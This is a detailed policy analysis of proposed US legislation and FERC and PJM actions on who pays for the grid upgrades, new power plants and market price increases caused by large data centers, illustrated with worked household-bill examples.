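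The customer would have to guarantee that it will build, or have someone else build, enough new generation to supply the site. The power would have to be deliverable to the data center and match its needs over time. Timing matters because a solar farm could produce as much electricity over a year as a data center uses and still leave the market short on winter evenings. The bill doesn't specify whether the match must hold every hour or only at times of peak demand. An hourly match would protect households better but cost developers more.

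The bill also does not define "new." Microsoft and Constellation Energy plan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which would add supply to the market, but FERC would have to decide whether a restarted plant qualifies. It would also have to decide whether to count a wind farm that was already under construction when a data center signed a contract for its output. Such a contract adds no supply if the wind farm would have opened anyway.

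Some data centers have tried to buy the output of existing plants next door, which can raise the market price as much as new demand does. If a data center took 300 MW from the $20 plants in the example, only 2,900 MW of cheaper supply would remain for 3,000 MW of demand, and the price would again jump to $100. According to the law firm BCLP, an order FERC issued for PJM in December 2025 stops existing plants from leaving to serve a neighboring data center until the necessary grid upgrades, paid for by the plant owner, are in service. The order keeps the lines reliable but does not replace the lost supply. Schiff's bill would also require a new plant to make up for any capacity that other customers lose.

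The weakest part of Schiff's requirement is its timing. The customer must guarantee that the plant will exist, but the provision sets no date for it and lets the data center open first. A data center that opened three years before its plant would raise prices for three years. Congress could fix this by limiting the data center's firm power to what its new plants can already supply.

State law may also be an obstacle. In *Sen. Schiff Introduces Legislation to Ensure Fair and Affordable Energy Costs* (2026), a collection of press coverage from Schiff's office, Ari Peskoe of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative called the idea generally feasible but noted that many states require new customers to buy all their electricity from the local utility. In those states, the developer would have to work through the utility, as Google did in Nevada.

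Developers would pay a lot for this protection. The $600 million plant in the example would cost the data center about $27 per MWh in its first year, before fuel. The richest companies could afford that more easily than smaller ones and could outbid other buyers for the plants that are quickest to build.

### Keeping data centers off the grid

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to remove data centers from the power market. Under their *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), or GRID Act, a new private data center of 20 MW or more could operate only if all its power, including backup power, came from sources separate from the grid. The rule would take effect 180 days after enactment, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

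The deadline depends on when a data center opens, so it would apply even to projects that are almost finished. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data-center operators, says the law would "upend the data center power market." A developer with a completed grid connection and a signed contract would have about six months to open or find another source of power. If it could do neither, the utility might be left with an unused connection.

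The GRID Act's rules for existing data centers deal more directly with market prices. For ten years, these sites could stay on the grid if they obtained a Zero Rate Effect Certificate from the Energy Department each year. The secretary of energy would study each site's effect on grid costs, capacity charges and wholesale prices, and would issue the certificate only if the site would not raise other customers' rates or its owner paid credits to offset the increase.

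In the market example, a 300 MW data center costs other customers $36 million over the 200 tight hours. A credit of that size would equal about $14 for each MWh the data center uses in a year. It would protect households without a new plant or a shutdown if the credits reached their bills.

But the effect of one data center depends on what the others do. Suppose two 150 MW data centers replace the single one. Removing either one would leave demand at 3,150 MW and the price at $40, so each is responsible for the whole increase and together they might pay for it twice. With three data centers of 110 MW each, removing any one would leave demand at 3,220 MW and the price at $100. None would have raised the price by itself, so all three could get certificates without paying anything. The secretary could avoid both results by studying the data centers as a group, but the bill has the secretary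 judge each one separately.

At the end of the ten years, the utility in the earlier example would still have to recover $375 million of the $500 million it spent on a data center. Unless contracts or credits covered that balance, households could have to pay it, even under a law meant to protect them.

#### What households lose when data centers leave

CAP's main objection is that an off-grid data center contributes nothing to the cost of the shared grid. In the earlier transmission example, a 300 MW data center that paid for its own equipment and a share of the existing system cut each household's charge by $1.09 a month. Households would lose that saving if the data center were off the grid. They would still be better off in a market as tight as the one in this section's example, because they would avoid the $3.60 increase. But if supply were plentiful, it would be better for them to have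 the data center on the grid.

Off-grid plants also compete with everyone else for fuel and equipment. Higgins and colleagues report that about a third of data centers now in development are off-grid, most of them powered by gas turbines. They estimate that these sites could burn 18 percent as much gas as the power sector used in 2025. Higher gas prices would raise households' heating and electricity bills. If gas prices added $2 to the $40 offer from the efficient gas plants, a household using 10 MWh a year would pay up to $1.67 more a month for electricity. Off-grid sites also take turbines that utilities or power companies might have used to relieve the shortage.

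A private power system also needs more spare equipment. Three 100 MW turbines can run a 300 MW data center only while all three work, so the owner needs at least one spare in case a turbine breaks down and another in case that happens while a second turbine is under maintenance. On the grid, many customers share the cost of reserve plants, and those plants can serve someone else when the data center doesn't need them.

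Higgins and colleagues also point to local pollution. Near Memphis, xAI installed 35 gas turbines it called temporary, which produce more electricity than all the city's households use. An NAACP lawsuit alleges that the site had no Clean Air Act permits. The GRID Act requires power sources to follow environmental laws based on their actual use and emissions, so an owner could not avoid stricter rules by calling a main power plant temporary. It doesn't limit how much gas data centers may burn.

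### Cutting use at peak hours

High prices often come from a small number of hours. If the data center in the market example cut its demand from 300 to 200 MW during the 200 tight hours, the market would not need the old plants and the price would stay at $40. The data center would give up 20,000 MWh, less than 1 percent of its annual use, and households would avoid the entire $3.60 a month.

The strongest national evidence comes from *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, which examined 22 grid regions that account for about 95 percent of the country's peak demand. It calculated how much steady new demand each region could add without exceeding its past seasonal peaks if the new customers cut back whenever demand came close to those peaks. Cuts equal to 0.25 percent of the new customers' maximum annual use would make room for 76,000 MW nationwide,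 and cuts of 1 percent would make room for 126,000 MW.

Those figures measure the room under past peaks, not how much demand data centers would agree to cut. The study did not model limits on transmission lines within each region, so some of the room may be far from where companies want to build. It also assumes that each region has enough plants to meet its past peaks safely, which is a weaker assumption in PJM, where supply is already short. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM expects data centers to add as much as 70,000 MW of demand in its region by 2038. Flexible operation could absorb a lot of growth over the next few years, but probably not the full 70,000 MW.

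Data centers can cut their use of grid power by running batteries or generators, slowing some of their computing, or moving it to another region. They can start doing this as soon as a site opens, making it the fastest remedy. Higgins and colleagues cite a study in which data centers that combined flexible connections with their own clean energy could connect to the grid three to five years sooner. That may be worth more to a developer than any savings on electricity.

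Price alone is unlikely to persuade companies to cut back, because an idle data center wastes very expensive computers. Schiff's bill would therefore require a binding agreement to reduce demand when the grid operator asks. It would also move a project ahead in the queue if its main backup source is a battery large enough to carry the site through outages and cuts. The bill sets no maximum number of hours for these cuts and lets the operator call for them for any reason it considers necessary. Lenders might hesitate to finance a data center until FERC or the operator sets a limit.

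Long shortages are harder to cover. A battery that replaces 100 MW for four hours on a hot afternoon must store 400 MWh. Covering a two-day winter storm would take 4,800 MWh, so many sites would run diesel generators or shut down instead. If the operator counts on a data center to cut back and it keeps running, other customers could lose power, so the agreement needs either penalties or equipment that lets the operator cut demand automatically. Schiff's bill allows FERC to require such equipment.

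Flexible demand also does little to hold down prices during the rest of the year. A data center that cuts back for 200 hours still buys power in the other 8,560, and it raises prices whenever its demand requires a more expensive plant to run.

### What PJM decided about large loads

In July, PJM's board adopted a plan that would let large loads connect without bringing new capacity, but would require them to cut their use or switch to backup power in limited circumstances, according to PJM (2026). Loads that brought their own capacity would avoid this obligation. Schiff's bill requires both new supply and flexibility, so it does not give developers this choice.

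FERC rejected most of PJM's large load interconnection plan on October 9. The commission found that the proposal to cut off large loads that lacked matching generation intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. It had already denied a complaint from PJM's market monitor, who wanted PJM to be able to refuse large loads until it had enough supply, according to RTO Insider. PJM therefore has to keep planning for new data centers but cannot yet require them to bring supply or use less power.

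The table shows where PJM's main measures stood at the start of December. It draws on Troutman Energy Report, PJM's announcements, and two more articles by Howland, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects* (2026) and *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| A registry of large loads, to improve forecasts | FERC accepted it on October 9 |
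| Required cuts for large loads without new supply | FERC rejected the plan on October 9 |
| Rules for large loads that bring their own supply | FERC rejected the plan on October 9 |
| A one-time purchase of new supply | PJM filed an amended plan on October 29 |
| Faster review of power plants that can open within three years | FERC approved it in June |
| A single one-year study of new plants and large loads | PJM proposed it on November 16 |

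The joint study could help match each data center with new supply. But PJM still needs FERC's approval, and even after a faster study, developers would have to build the plants.

### Funding new supply through long contracts

Investors hesitate to build a plant if high prices might last only a few years. A long contract gives them a steady income, and regulators can assign its cost to the customers who made the plant necessary. PJM would do this for the whole region through a one-time purchase it calls a reliability backstop. It would pay for new capacity for up to 15 years, at an average of no more than $555 per MW per day (PJM 2026).

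The original target was the 6,831 MW shortfall from July's auction. Buying that much at the maximum price would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or almost $21 billion over 15 years. PJM would reduce the target by any qualifying supply that data centers had already secured through private contracts.

FERC accepted the first version on September 29 but suspended it for five months over concerns about how to divide the cost, how much collateral to require, and what utilities would owe if they left PJM. PJM postponed the purchase, and FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). The amended plan would open bidding on March 1, 2027, and announce the results on May 10. FERC normally has 60 days to act on such a filing, so a decision could come around the end of December.

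The new plan divides the cost according to how much large-load demand each area expects to add between the summer of 2026 and the delivery year that starts in June 2028. An area without new data centers would owe little or nothing. But PJM would charge the companies that supply retail customers, not the data centers. If the invented utility's area added one 300 MW data center, the area's suppliers would owe about $61 million a year at the maximum price. If they spread that over all customers by peak demand, each household would pay $5.52 a month. PJM says the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from such cost shifts, Howland reported in August.

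Long contracts also make a wrong forecast more expensive. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) cites Jefferies analysts who say the purchase might shrink to only 630 MW because utilities have lowered their large-load forecasts. If the lower forecasts are right, buying the original amount would have committed customers to 15 years of payments for thousands of megawatts that the region would not need by 2028. In that case, July's auction also charged households partly for demand that utilities no longer expect by then.

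It isn't clear whether developers canceled projects or utilities just became more careful. AEP Ohio's earlier forecasts were probably too high, but basing charges on expected growth gives utilities a reason to report less growth. If the new forecasts are too low, PJM will buy too little capacity and prices will stay high.

Schiff's bill would require grid operators to have a forecast that counts large loads only if they have shown proof of commitment, such as a service contract or collateral. But the requirement applies to "at least 1 category of load forecast," so an operator could use the strict forecast for one purpose and a looser one for its capacity auctions. Requiring the strict forecast in the auctions would do more to hold down household bills.

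Even a purchase of the right size will not bring much relief soon. A developer that wins a contract in May 2027 will have about 13 months until the 2028 delivery year begins. Batteries and upgrades to existing plants might be ready by then, but a large new gas plant probably won't.

### Expanding supply for everyone

Congress can also try to make more power available to all buyers, regardless of who caused the shortage. In the market example, another 100 MW of supply at $40 or less would keep the price from jumping, just as a 100 MW cut in the data center's demand would. Added supply had the same effect in Texas, where Higgins and colleagues report that batteries saved $750 million in the power market during a January 2024 winter storm by replacing expensive gas plants.

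The main Democratic bill of this kind is the *Energy Bills Relief Act* (2026). Representatives Sean Casten of Illinois and Mike Levin of California introduced it in March with the support of 122 House Democrats, according to *Dems' new energy bill could lower costs for American households* (2026), a page from the House Sustainable Energy and Environment Coalition. The bill would restore the clean-energy tax credits that Republicans reduced in 2025. It would also bar federal agencies from holding wind, solar and battery projects to stricter procedures than oil, gas and coal projects. The Interior Department could not approve drilling on an onshore federal oil or gas lease unless it had approved a wind or solar project in the previous 120 days.

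The credits used to cover up to half of a project's construction cost. Higgins and colleagues say their repeal will keep about 500,000 MW of wind, solar and batteries from being built over the next decade, and will cost the average household $110 in 2026, or about $9 a month. If those estimates are roughly right, restoring the credits could save a typical household more than most of the grid-cost rules in the other bills would. But taxpayers would pay for the credits, and data centers would also benefit from the cheaper power.

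The Energy Bills Relief Act would also make it harder for the Energy Department to keep old plants open through emergency orders. FERC would have to publish the expected cost of each order within 30 days, and the department would have to study cheaper alternatives before renewing one. Higgins and colleagues put the cost of recent orders at more than $250 million. Closing these plants would save customers money where other supply is available. In a market as short of supply as PJM's, though, an old plant can also hold down the price for everyone, so closing it could raise costs by more than it saves.

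The coalition says the bill would shift more infrastructure costs onto data centers and other large users. Its measures to increase the power supply do not depend on that shift, and would help even where electricity bills have risen for reasons other than data centers. But companies could use up the new supply by building more data centers, so these measures work best alongside rules on who pays for infrastructure.

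Tax credits cannot remove the bottleneck in grid connections. The Senate Energy Committee argues that connecting 15 percent of the projects in PJM's queue would have provided the 10,000 MW needed to keep prices near their earlier level. Texas added about 43,000 MW of generation from 2020 to 2024, while PJM, a grid twice as large, added 18,000 MW. The committee credits a Texas process that connects plants about two years faster, and describes a bill that would give other grid operators 180 days to propose a similar one.

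Under this approach, a plant can connect before the grid can deliver its full output at all times, and it accepts cuts to its output when the lines are crowded. This should lower energy prices, but it would do less to lower PJM's capacity prices, because a plant generally can't sell capacity until it shows that its power can reach customers during shortages.

PJM's own, smaller fast track will consider up to ten requests a year for two years, from projects of at least 250 MW. Twenty projects of that minimum size would add 5,000 MW if PJM accepted them and they all opened. House Republicans' version, the GRID Power Act, would let grid operators move plants that can run on demand ahead of others in the queue, according to *House Report 119-295*. That could bring more reliable capacity, but it might delay the solar and battery projects that are often quickest to build.

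FERC Commissioner David Rosner has warned that PJM's price signals "cannot do the job alone," because states control where companies can build power plants and power lines. A state that rejects new plants can therefore keep prices high for its neighbors, even if Congress restores every tax credit.

### The Center for American Progress's alternative

CAP's plan would keep data centers on the grid and make them pay more to use it. Each new data center would pay a connection fee covering the up-front cost of the grid equipment and generating capacity it requires. The developer could spend part of the fee on its own clean power, and a larger part if that power closely matched the site's demand. This resembles Schiff's requirement, but it lets a developer pay for new supply without having to arrange it.

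States would also have to put data centers in their own rate class, which would pay at least as large a share of the system's total costs as its share of electricity use. Basing the share on total use favors households. In the first section's example, a 300 MW data center would account for 18 percent of electricity use but only 9 percent of peak demand. Developers could reasonably object that utilities size much of the grid for the peak, so this rule might charge them more than the costs they cause.

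To discourage off-grid gas plants, CAP proposes taxing data centers' electricity use, with a higher rate for power they generate on site by burning fuel. The plan would set the off-grid tax above the total that a comparable grid-connected site pays for its connection, electricity and tax. If a 300 MW site on the grid paid $80 per MWh in total, an off-grid site of the same size would owe more than $210 million a year in tax, on top of the cost of its own turbines and fuel. A tax that high would nearly amount to a ban. A lower tax might be enough to keep most data centers on the grid, since an off-grid site already has to pay for its own backup.

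The connection fee would pay for new plants, but households would still face higher market prices until those plants opened. To protect them in the meantime, CAP proposes a federal fund, costing about $129 billion, for states that freeze household rates from 2029 through 2032. The plan would save the average household $921 over the four years, or about $19 a month. Taxpayers would pay for the fund, and CAP warns that its cost would grow if data centers did not pay their share.

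## Deciding whether federal or state regulators enforce the rules

Although state commissions set the electricity prices that households pay, most of the proposed legislation is federal. Congress can declare that data centers should cover their own costs, but it mostly cannot command the state officials who would apply that rule to electricity bills.

Suppose a 200 MW data center wants to connect to the hypothetical utility from the earlier sections, in a state whose commission has no rules for data centers and no plans to write any. The utility owns its power plants and would build a new one for the site. If it spreads the new costs over all its customers by peak demand, households would pay 1,800/3,200, or about 56 percent, of those costs.

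| New cost | Investment | First-year cost | Per household, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the grid | $40 million | $4.8 million | $0.45 |
| Upgrades to the shared network | $60 million | $7.2 million | $0.68 |
| Power plant | $400 million | $48 million | $4.50 |
| Total | $500 million | $60 million | $5.63 |

The data center would also take over part of the cost of the existing system. For transmission alone, that would save each household about 75 cents a month, so the net increase would be smaller than $5.63.

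### The line in the Federal Power Act

Section 201 of the Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between FERC and the states. It lets FERC regulate wholesale sales but excludes "any other sale of electric energy," meaning retail sales, and most regulation of power plants and local distribution lines. Congress wrote the law in 1935 mainly to regulate wholesale sales across state lines, which nobody was regulating after the Supreme Court ruled in 1927 that states could not.

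A data center doesn't fit neatly under either federal or state authority. It may connect directly to a high-voltage line, which looks like transmission, but it usually buys its power at retail. In *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), the Supreme Court let FERC regulate practices that directly affect wholesale prices, even when they also influence retail prices. FERC still may not set retail prices.

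States also regulate some transmission charges. Many utilities in the Southeast and the West sell power and delivery as one package. FERC left the transmission part of those packages to the states, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in *New York v. FERC* (2002). Where utilities sell power this way, the state commission decides how much of the $60 million network upgrade the data center pays for, unless Congress or FERC changes the rule.

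FERC has recently been cautious about the boundary between federal and state authority, which was one reason it rejected most of PJM's plan for large loads in October. But a statute sets that boundary, so Congress can change it.

### What Congress can require of a state commission

The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) is the main tool Congress has used to influence retail electricity prices without taking over their regulation. It lists standards for electric utilities. A state commission must consider each standard after public notice and a hearing, then decide in writing whether adopting it would promote conservation, efficiency and fair rates. The commission may decline to adopt a standard if it publishes its reasons.

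Mississippi and its utility commission argued that even this was unconstitutional, and a federal district court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), by five votes to four on the duty to consider. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, reasoned that Congress could have displaced all state regulation of electricity because the power system is part of interstate commerce. Congress could therefore let states keep regulating on the condition that they consider federal proposals. Blackmun also stressed that no state had to adopt any of the standards.

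Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, writing that the law would "conscript state utility commissions into the national bureaucratic army." She argued that states were not really free to stop regulating utilities, because no state could leave its residents with an unregulated monopoly.

O'Connor's view of federal power later prevailed in other cases. In *New York v. United States* (1992), she wrote for a majority that Congress may not order a state to enact or run a federal regulatory program. The Court left the 1982 decision standing because PURPA only required states to consider federal standards. A law directing every state commission to charge data centers their full cost would therefore probably fail in court, and "shall consider" is close to the strongest command Congress can give them.

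Under current law, Congress cannot force state regulators to follow federal standards when they set rates, as Gold (2026) reports in *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs*, citing the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). But Congress could take the decision away from state regulators by giving a federal agency the power to set a price that a state now sets. It can also regulate utilities and data centers directly, since they are private companies, or attach conditions to federal grants.

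### The Ratepayer Protection Act

On June 18, Representatives Gabe Evans and Kathy Castor introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, which would add a standard to PURPA's list. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), the version prepared for the July committee meeting, would require a data center's rates to recover the "full, incremental cost" of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade needed to serve it, even if the data center ended its contract or stopped buying power. The utility would also have to obtain financial guarantees or contributions covering the cost before it built anything.

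If a commission adopted and enforced this standard, the $5.63 in the example would stay off household bills. The standard covers power plants as well as wires, and the guarantee addresses the risk of early closure. It applies to data centers with a combined peak demand of at least 100 MW "at a single site or campus," so a developer could not avoid it by running two connections to the same campus.

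The standard covers only customers that request or sign a contract after the law takes effect, which would give developers a reason to sign before then. Commissions would have a year to begin their review or schedule a hearing, and two years to decide. Under PURPA, a commission that misses the deadline must take up the standard in the first rate case that begins more than three years after enactment.

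The same duties would apply to cooperatives and city-owned utilities that set their own prices. Landsman's bill exempts most of them. PURPA does not cover utilities that sell less than 500,000 MWh a year, roughly the use of 50,000 homes. A small rural cooperative could therefore sign up a huge data center before becoming subject to the law.

#### From a unanimous committee to a blocked vote

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act 52-0 on July 21. The late decision to narrow the bill to data centers won the steel industry's support but lost the data-center trade group's, according to Davidson (2026), in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*.

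The narrower scope also drew criticism from outside the industry. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) endorses the principle that large customers should pay for the upgrades they need, but objects to limiting it to one kind of customer. The objection makes sense in terms of cost, because a chip factory that draws 200 MW can require the same substation as a data center.

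The full House passed the bill 417-3 on September 16. Republican leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* (2026). Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican in a close race, had introduced the Senate's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) in July, and the Senate took up the proposal on September 30.

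The Senate vote was 57-43, according to PRIA, a site that tracks legislation. Supporters were three votes short of the 60 they needed to proceed. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least four senators from outside the party voted yes.

#### Was it toothless?

Schumer attacked the bill in the days before the vote. Democrats called it toothless, according to National Journal's *Dems say Husted's data-center bill is toothless. Will it matter?* (2026). National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026), published after the vote, five weeks before the midterm elections, reported that they also called it little more than political messaging.

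The charge is a fair description of the bill's legal force. A commission could hold a hearing with the data center and the utility, decline the standard and explain why, and nobody would owe a penalty. Like Van Hollen's bill, this one would exempt utilities in states that had already considered a comparable standard, even if the state had rejected it. The states most likely to adopt the standard were already moving that way. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners quoted in Howland (2026), *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, said the bill would "largely reinforce" a shift that was underway as more states adopted special tariffs.

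These bills appear to demand little, judging by a cost estimate for a similar bill that would also add a PURPA standard. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3628, State Planning for Reliability and Affordability Act* (2025) found no effect on federal spending or revenue. It treated the duty on states as an expansion of an existing mandate with a small administrative cost. That figure includes only the cost of holding the review and excludes what data centers would pay if a state then adopted a standard.

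There is still a decent case for the bill as a first step. Consumer advocates in a state with an inactive commission would get a hearing, a deadline and a written decision they could challenge. A commissioner who wanted to act would have a text that 417 House members had endorsed. Consumer Reports welcomed the committee's vote but noted that adoption would be optional. Castor argued in *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026) that the data center, rather than families, farmers and small businesses, should pay for the power and upgrades it needs.

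Democrats' objection also applies to Van Hollen's Power for the People Act, which is part of their own program, because it has just as little power over retail rates.

Blocking the Ratepayer Protection Act probably did households little harm. Even if the Senate had passed it in September and Trump had signed it at once, states could have waited until the fall of 2028 to decide on its standard. BAAJA, now law, has binding rules on transmission charges, but it is not a full substitute because the bill's standard also covered power plants.

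#### A separate House bill with a similar aim

The *Protecting Families from AI Data Center Energy Costs Act* (H.R. 6529) is easy to confuse with H.R. 9340. Landsman introduced it in December 2025, six months before the Ratepayer Protection Act. H.R. 6529 would have FERC hold a conference within 90 days on how to protect households and small businesses from the costs of large loads. State regulators, utilities, ratepayer advocates and data-center companies would take part. FERC would send Congress its recommendations within 180 days after that.

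The Protecting Families from AI Data Center Energy Costs Act sets no standard and gives no one new power over prices. The House energy committee approved it 44-0 on the same day as the Ratepayer Protection Act, according to LegiScan. Targeted News Service reported that CBO issued a cost estimate for the bill on September 10, six days before the House voted on the Ratepayer Protection Act. The estimate covers only a conference and a report, so it is not evidence about the Ratepayer Protection Act.

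By March, Landsman had moved on to something much more forceful, the No Harm Data Centers Act.

### FERC rules for connecting large loads

FERC could also act under its existing authority. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed it to consider a national rule for connecting loads above 20 MW to the transmission system. The legal argument is that connecting to an interstate line affects transmission service, so FERC can regulate the terms of the connection even if the customer buys power at retail. State regulators answered that connecting retail customers has always been their job.

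A court would now decide that dispute without deferring to FERC's reading, because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous laws in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A FERC rule based on the 1935 act could therefore spend years in court or be struck down.

FERC has been handling large loads through its oversight of grid operators. In early December, it had not yet decided on PJM's latest proposal, which is to study new power plants and large loads together. A better study process helps a utility identify the equipment a data center needs, but it does not determine who pays for it.

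Heinrich's GRID Savings Act would strengthen FERC's position by requiring a connection rule. In the example, the act would remove 45 cents for the connection and 68 cents for the network upgrade from each household's bill, though the data center's later credits could add back up to 68 cents. The act would not make the data center pay for its power plant, which is 80 percent of the total cost.

### Conditions on transmission service

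Congress can also write a condition into the tariffs under which utilities provide transmission. A utility that sells interstate transmission service needs a tariff that complies with federal law, so the condition binds it whatever its state commission does. FERC can add a condition only if it finds that the change is just and reasonable, but Congress can require one without that finding.

BAAJA is based partly on this idea. Shortly before the Senate vote, Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues (2026) modeled BAAJA for the research firm Rhodium Group in *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills*. They project that the provisions they studied would cut the average household's bill by $41 to $66 in 2035, or about $3.40 to $5.50 a month, and lower bills in at least 46 states. But these savings also come from cheaper power lines, more gas pipelines and more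 certain permits for wind farms.

The modeling assumes that the ban on cost shifting works as written, and much depends on whether it does. State commissions still divide FERC's charges among a utility's customers, so someone has to compare the federal charge with the retail bill to check for cost shifting. The reporting requirement in Heinrich's bill would make that comparison easier.

BAAJA may also not cover the cost of the power plant. Kolus and colleagues describe its protection as making data centers pay for what their growth adds "to the grid." Unless regulators interpret that to include generation, BAAJA would remove at most $1.13 a month in the example and leave $4.50.

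### Letting FERC set data centers' retail prices

Landsman's No Harm Data Centers Act would solve this by changing how the Federal Power Act divides authority between federal and state regulators. The retail prices FERC approved would then include the cost of power plants. The 1982 decision supports Congress's power to make this change, since Blackmun reasoned from the premise that Congress could displace state regulation of electricity.

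According to the bill-tracking site congress.wiki, the change would reduce state and local control and could conflict with state energy policy. States with strong rules have the most to lose, because FERC's sole authority would probably displace the tariffs now in force in Ohio and Oregon, including their minimum charges. A future FERC might then replace them with weaker ones. A mistake in FERC's formula would also affect nearly the whole country, rather than the one state that a state commission regulates.

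Splitting one utility's customers between two regulators could also leave households paying costs that their state commission attributes to a data center. Suppose FERC decides that the data center in the example caused $50 million of the $60 million in new yearly costs, while the state commission believes it caused all of them. The commission would have no authority to charge the data center for the remaining $10 million. If the spending was reasonable, the utility would have a strong claim to recover that $10 million from someone. Dividing it among the other customers would add $1.00 a month to each household's bill.

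FERC would also have to do a job it has never done, starting 90 days after enactment. Landsman's earlier proposal, a conference followed by recommendations, would have been a sensible way to prepare.

### A federal permit for data centers

Debbie Dingell's Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act, H.R. 11175, would leave rates to the states and require developers to cover their projects' power costs. A new Office of Data Center Responsibility in the Energy Department would issue the permits developers need to build and operate covered data centers, and would check that they cover those costs. The department would have a year to write the rules, according to Edwards.

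The office would publish each application within 30 days and let residents comment. Applicants would disclose how much power they expected to use, where it would come from, what they had arranged with the utility or grid operator, and how long the site would last. Knowing the site's expected life would help a utility judge whether a line with a 40-year life made sense. Developers would also pay for an environmental review and reach agreements with local governments on roads and emergency services.

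In the example, the office could refuse the permit unless the developer agreed to pay for the whole $500 million investment. If the state commission had no tariff for collecting that money, the developer would have to ask for one or negotiate a special contract that the commission approved. Today a data center can benefit when a commission does nothing, because the old tariff spreads its costs over all customers. Under a permit system, inaction would instead hurt the developer, which could not open until the commission gave it a way to pay.

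Existing sites would need permits beginning in 2028, but the rules for those permits might not be ready by then. If Congress enacted a new version of the bill in July 2027, the department would have until July 2028 to write the rules.

The threat of refusal is also less believable for a site that is already running. Suppose the 200 MW data center had opened at the start of 2022. By 2028, the utility would still have $425 million of its $500 million investment to recover. Shutting the site down would leave other customers to pay all of it, so the department would have good reason to grant a permit on whatever terms it could get. The bill could avoid this by letting the department charge the owner of an existing site for costs that households now bear, with a fine for not paying, but Edwards does not mention a fine.

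Some Republicans oppose any federal role in deciding where data centers go. PRIA's *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* describes a bill from Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan that would stop federal agencies from overriding state and local decisions on sites outside federal land. His bill could coexist with Dingell's if her permit were an additional requirement and towns could still refuse a data center. Senator Ed Markey's discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts*, takes a more cooperative approach, under which a federal commission would consult state utility commissions, zoning boards and consumer advocates about data centers.

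### The 200 MW data center under each route

The table shows the example under five routes. The entry for a transmission condition assumes that Congress places the condition under the Federal Power Act, so the Act's usual penalties would apply.

| Route | Who decides | What the data center could have to pay for | Penalty | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | State commission | All the equipment and the plant, if the commission adopts the standard | None for declining | Any person, in state court, to make the commission hold its review |
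| GRID Savings Act | FERC | The connection, and the network upgrade subject to credits | Up to $1 million a day, before inflation adjustments | Anyone affected, after a complaint to FERC |
| Condition on transmission service | FERC, then the state commission | Transmission costs | Up to $1 million a day, before inflation adjustments | Anyone affected, after a complaint to FERC |
| No Harm Data Centers Act | FERC | All the equipment and the plant | Up to $10 million a day | Anyone affected, after a complaint to FERC |
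| Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act | Energy Department | All the equipment and the plant | No permit to build or operate | The developer or an affected resident, in federal court |

Households have only a limited right to sue under PURPA. A resident could ask a state court to order the commission to conduct a review it had skipped. A resident who took part in the commission's case could also challenge its decision in that court. But the judge would apply the state's own rules for reviewing such decisions, which usually favor the commission if it gave adequate reasons.

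Under the Federal Power Act, a household that wants a better rate must complain to FERC and then ask FERC to reconsider before it can go to a federal appeals court. Few families would do that over $5.63 a month, so the state ratepayer advocate or a large industrial customer would bring the case, as Maryland's advocate has done over transmission costs.

The routes also take different amounts of time. If Congress enacted all of them on July 1, 2027, FERC's control of retail prices would begin at the end of September 2027. The connection and permit rules would be due by July 2028, and a state commission would have until July 2029 to decide on the PURPA standard. A data center with a contract signed in August 2027 might be under construction before the slower rules existed.

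### A commission that does nothing

If the state commission in the example never adopts its own rule, the amount left on each household's monthly bill differs greatly between these routes. The figures include only the cost of the new equipment and the plant, assume that federal agencies carry out their role, and exclude BAAJA from the other rows.

| Route | Left on each household's bill |
|---|---|
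| Ratepayer Protection Act | $5.63 |
| GRID Savings Act | $4.50 to $5.18 |
| Condition on transmission service | At least $4.50 |
| No Harm Data Centers Act | $0 if FERC assigns every cost correctly |
| Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act | $0, but the data center may not open |

None of the five makes an unwilling commission adopt a better tariff. The PURPA route requires the commission to hold a hearing and give reasons. FERC's connection and transmission rules apply to the utility instead. They work well for wires but do not cover power plants. Only Landsman's bill replaces the commission's decision about the data center's price, so it is the strongest option when a state does nothing. Dingell's permit comes close for new sites, because it makes the developer push for a state tariff.

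The gap between these routes is narrower in states where the utility owns only wires, because the utility's rates include no $400 million plant and FERC's authority covers more of the costs the data center adds. The rise in market prices described in the previous section would remain under all five routes unless regulators also required new supply or credits.

Even Landsman's bill would depend partly on state regulators. If FERC made the data center pay $60 million a year more, household prices would fall only when the state commission counted that money in a rate case. Until then, the utility could keep part of it as extra profit. Many utilities also pass certain costs through automatically between rate cases, so an inactive state commission can let household bills rise without voting for an increase.

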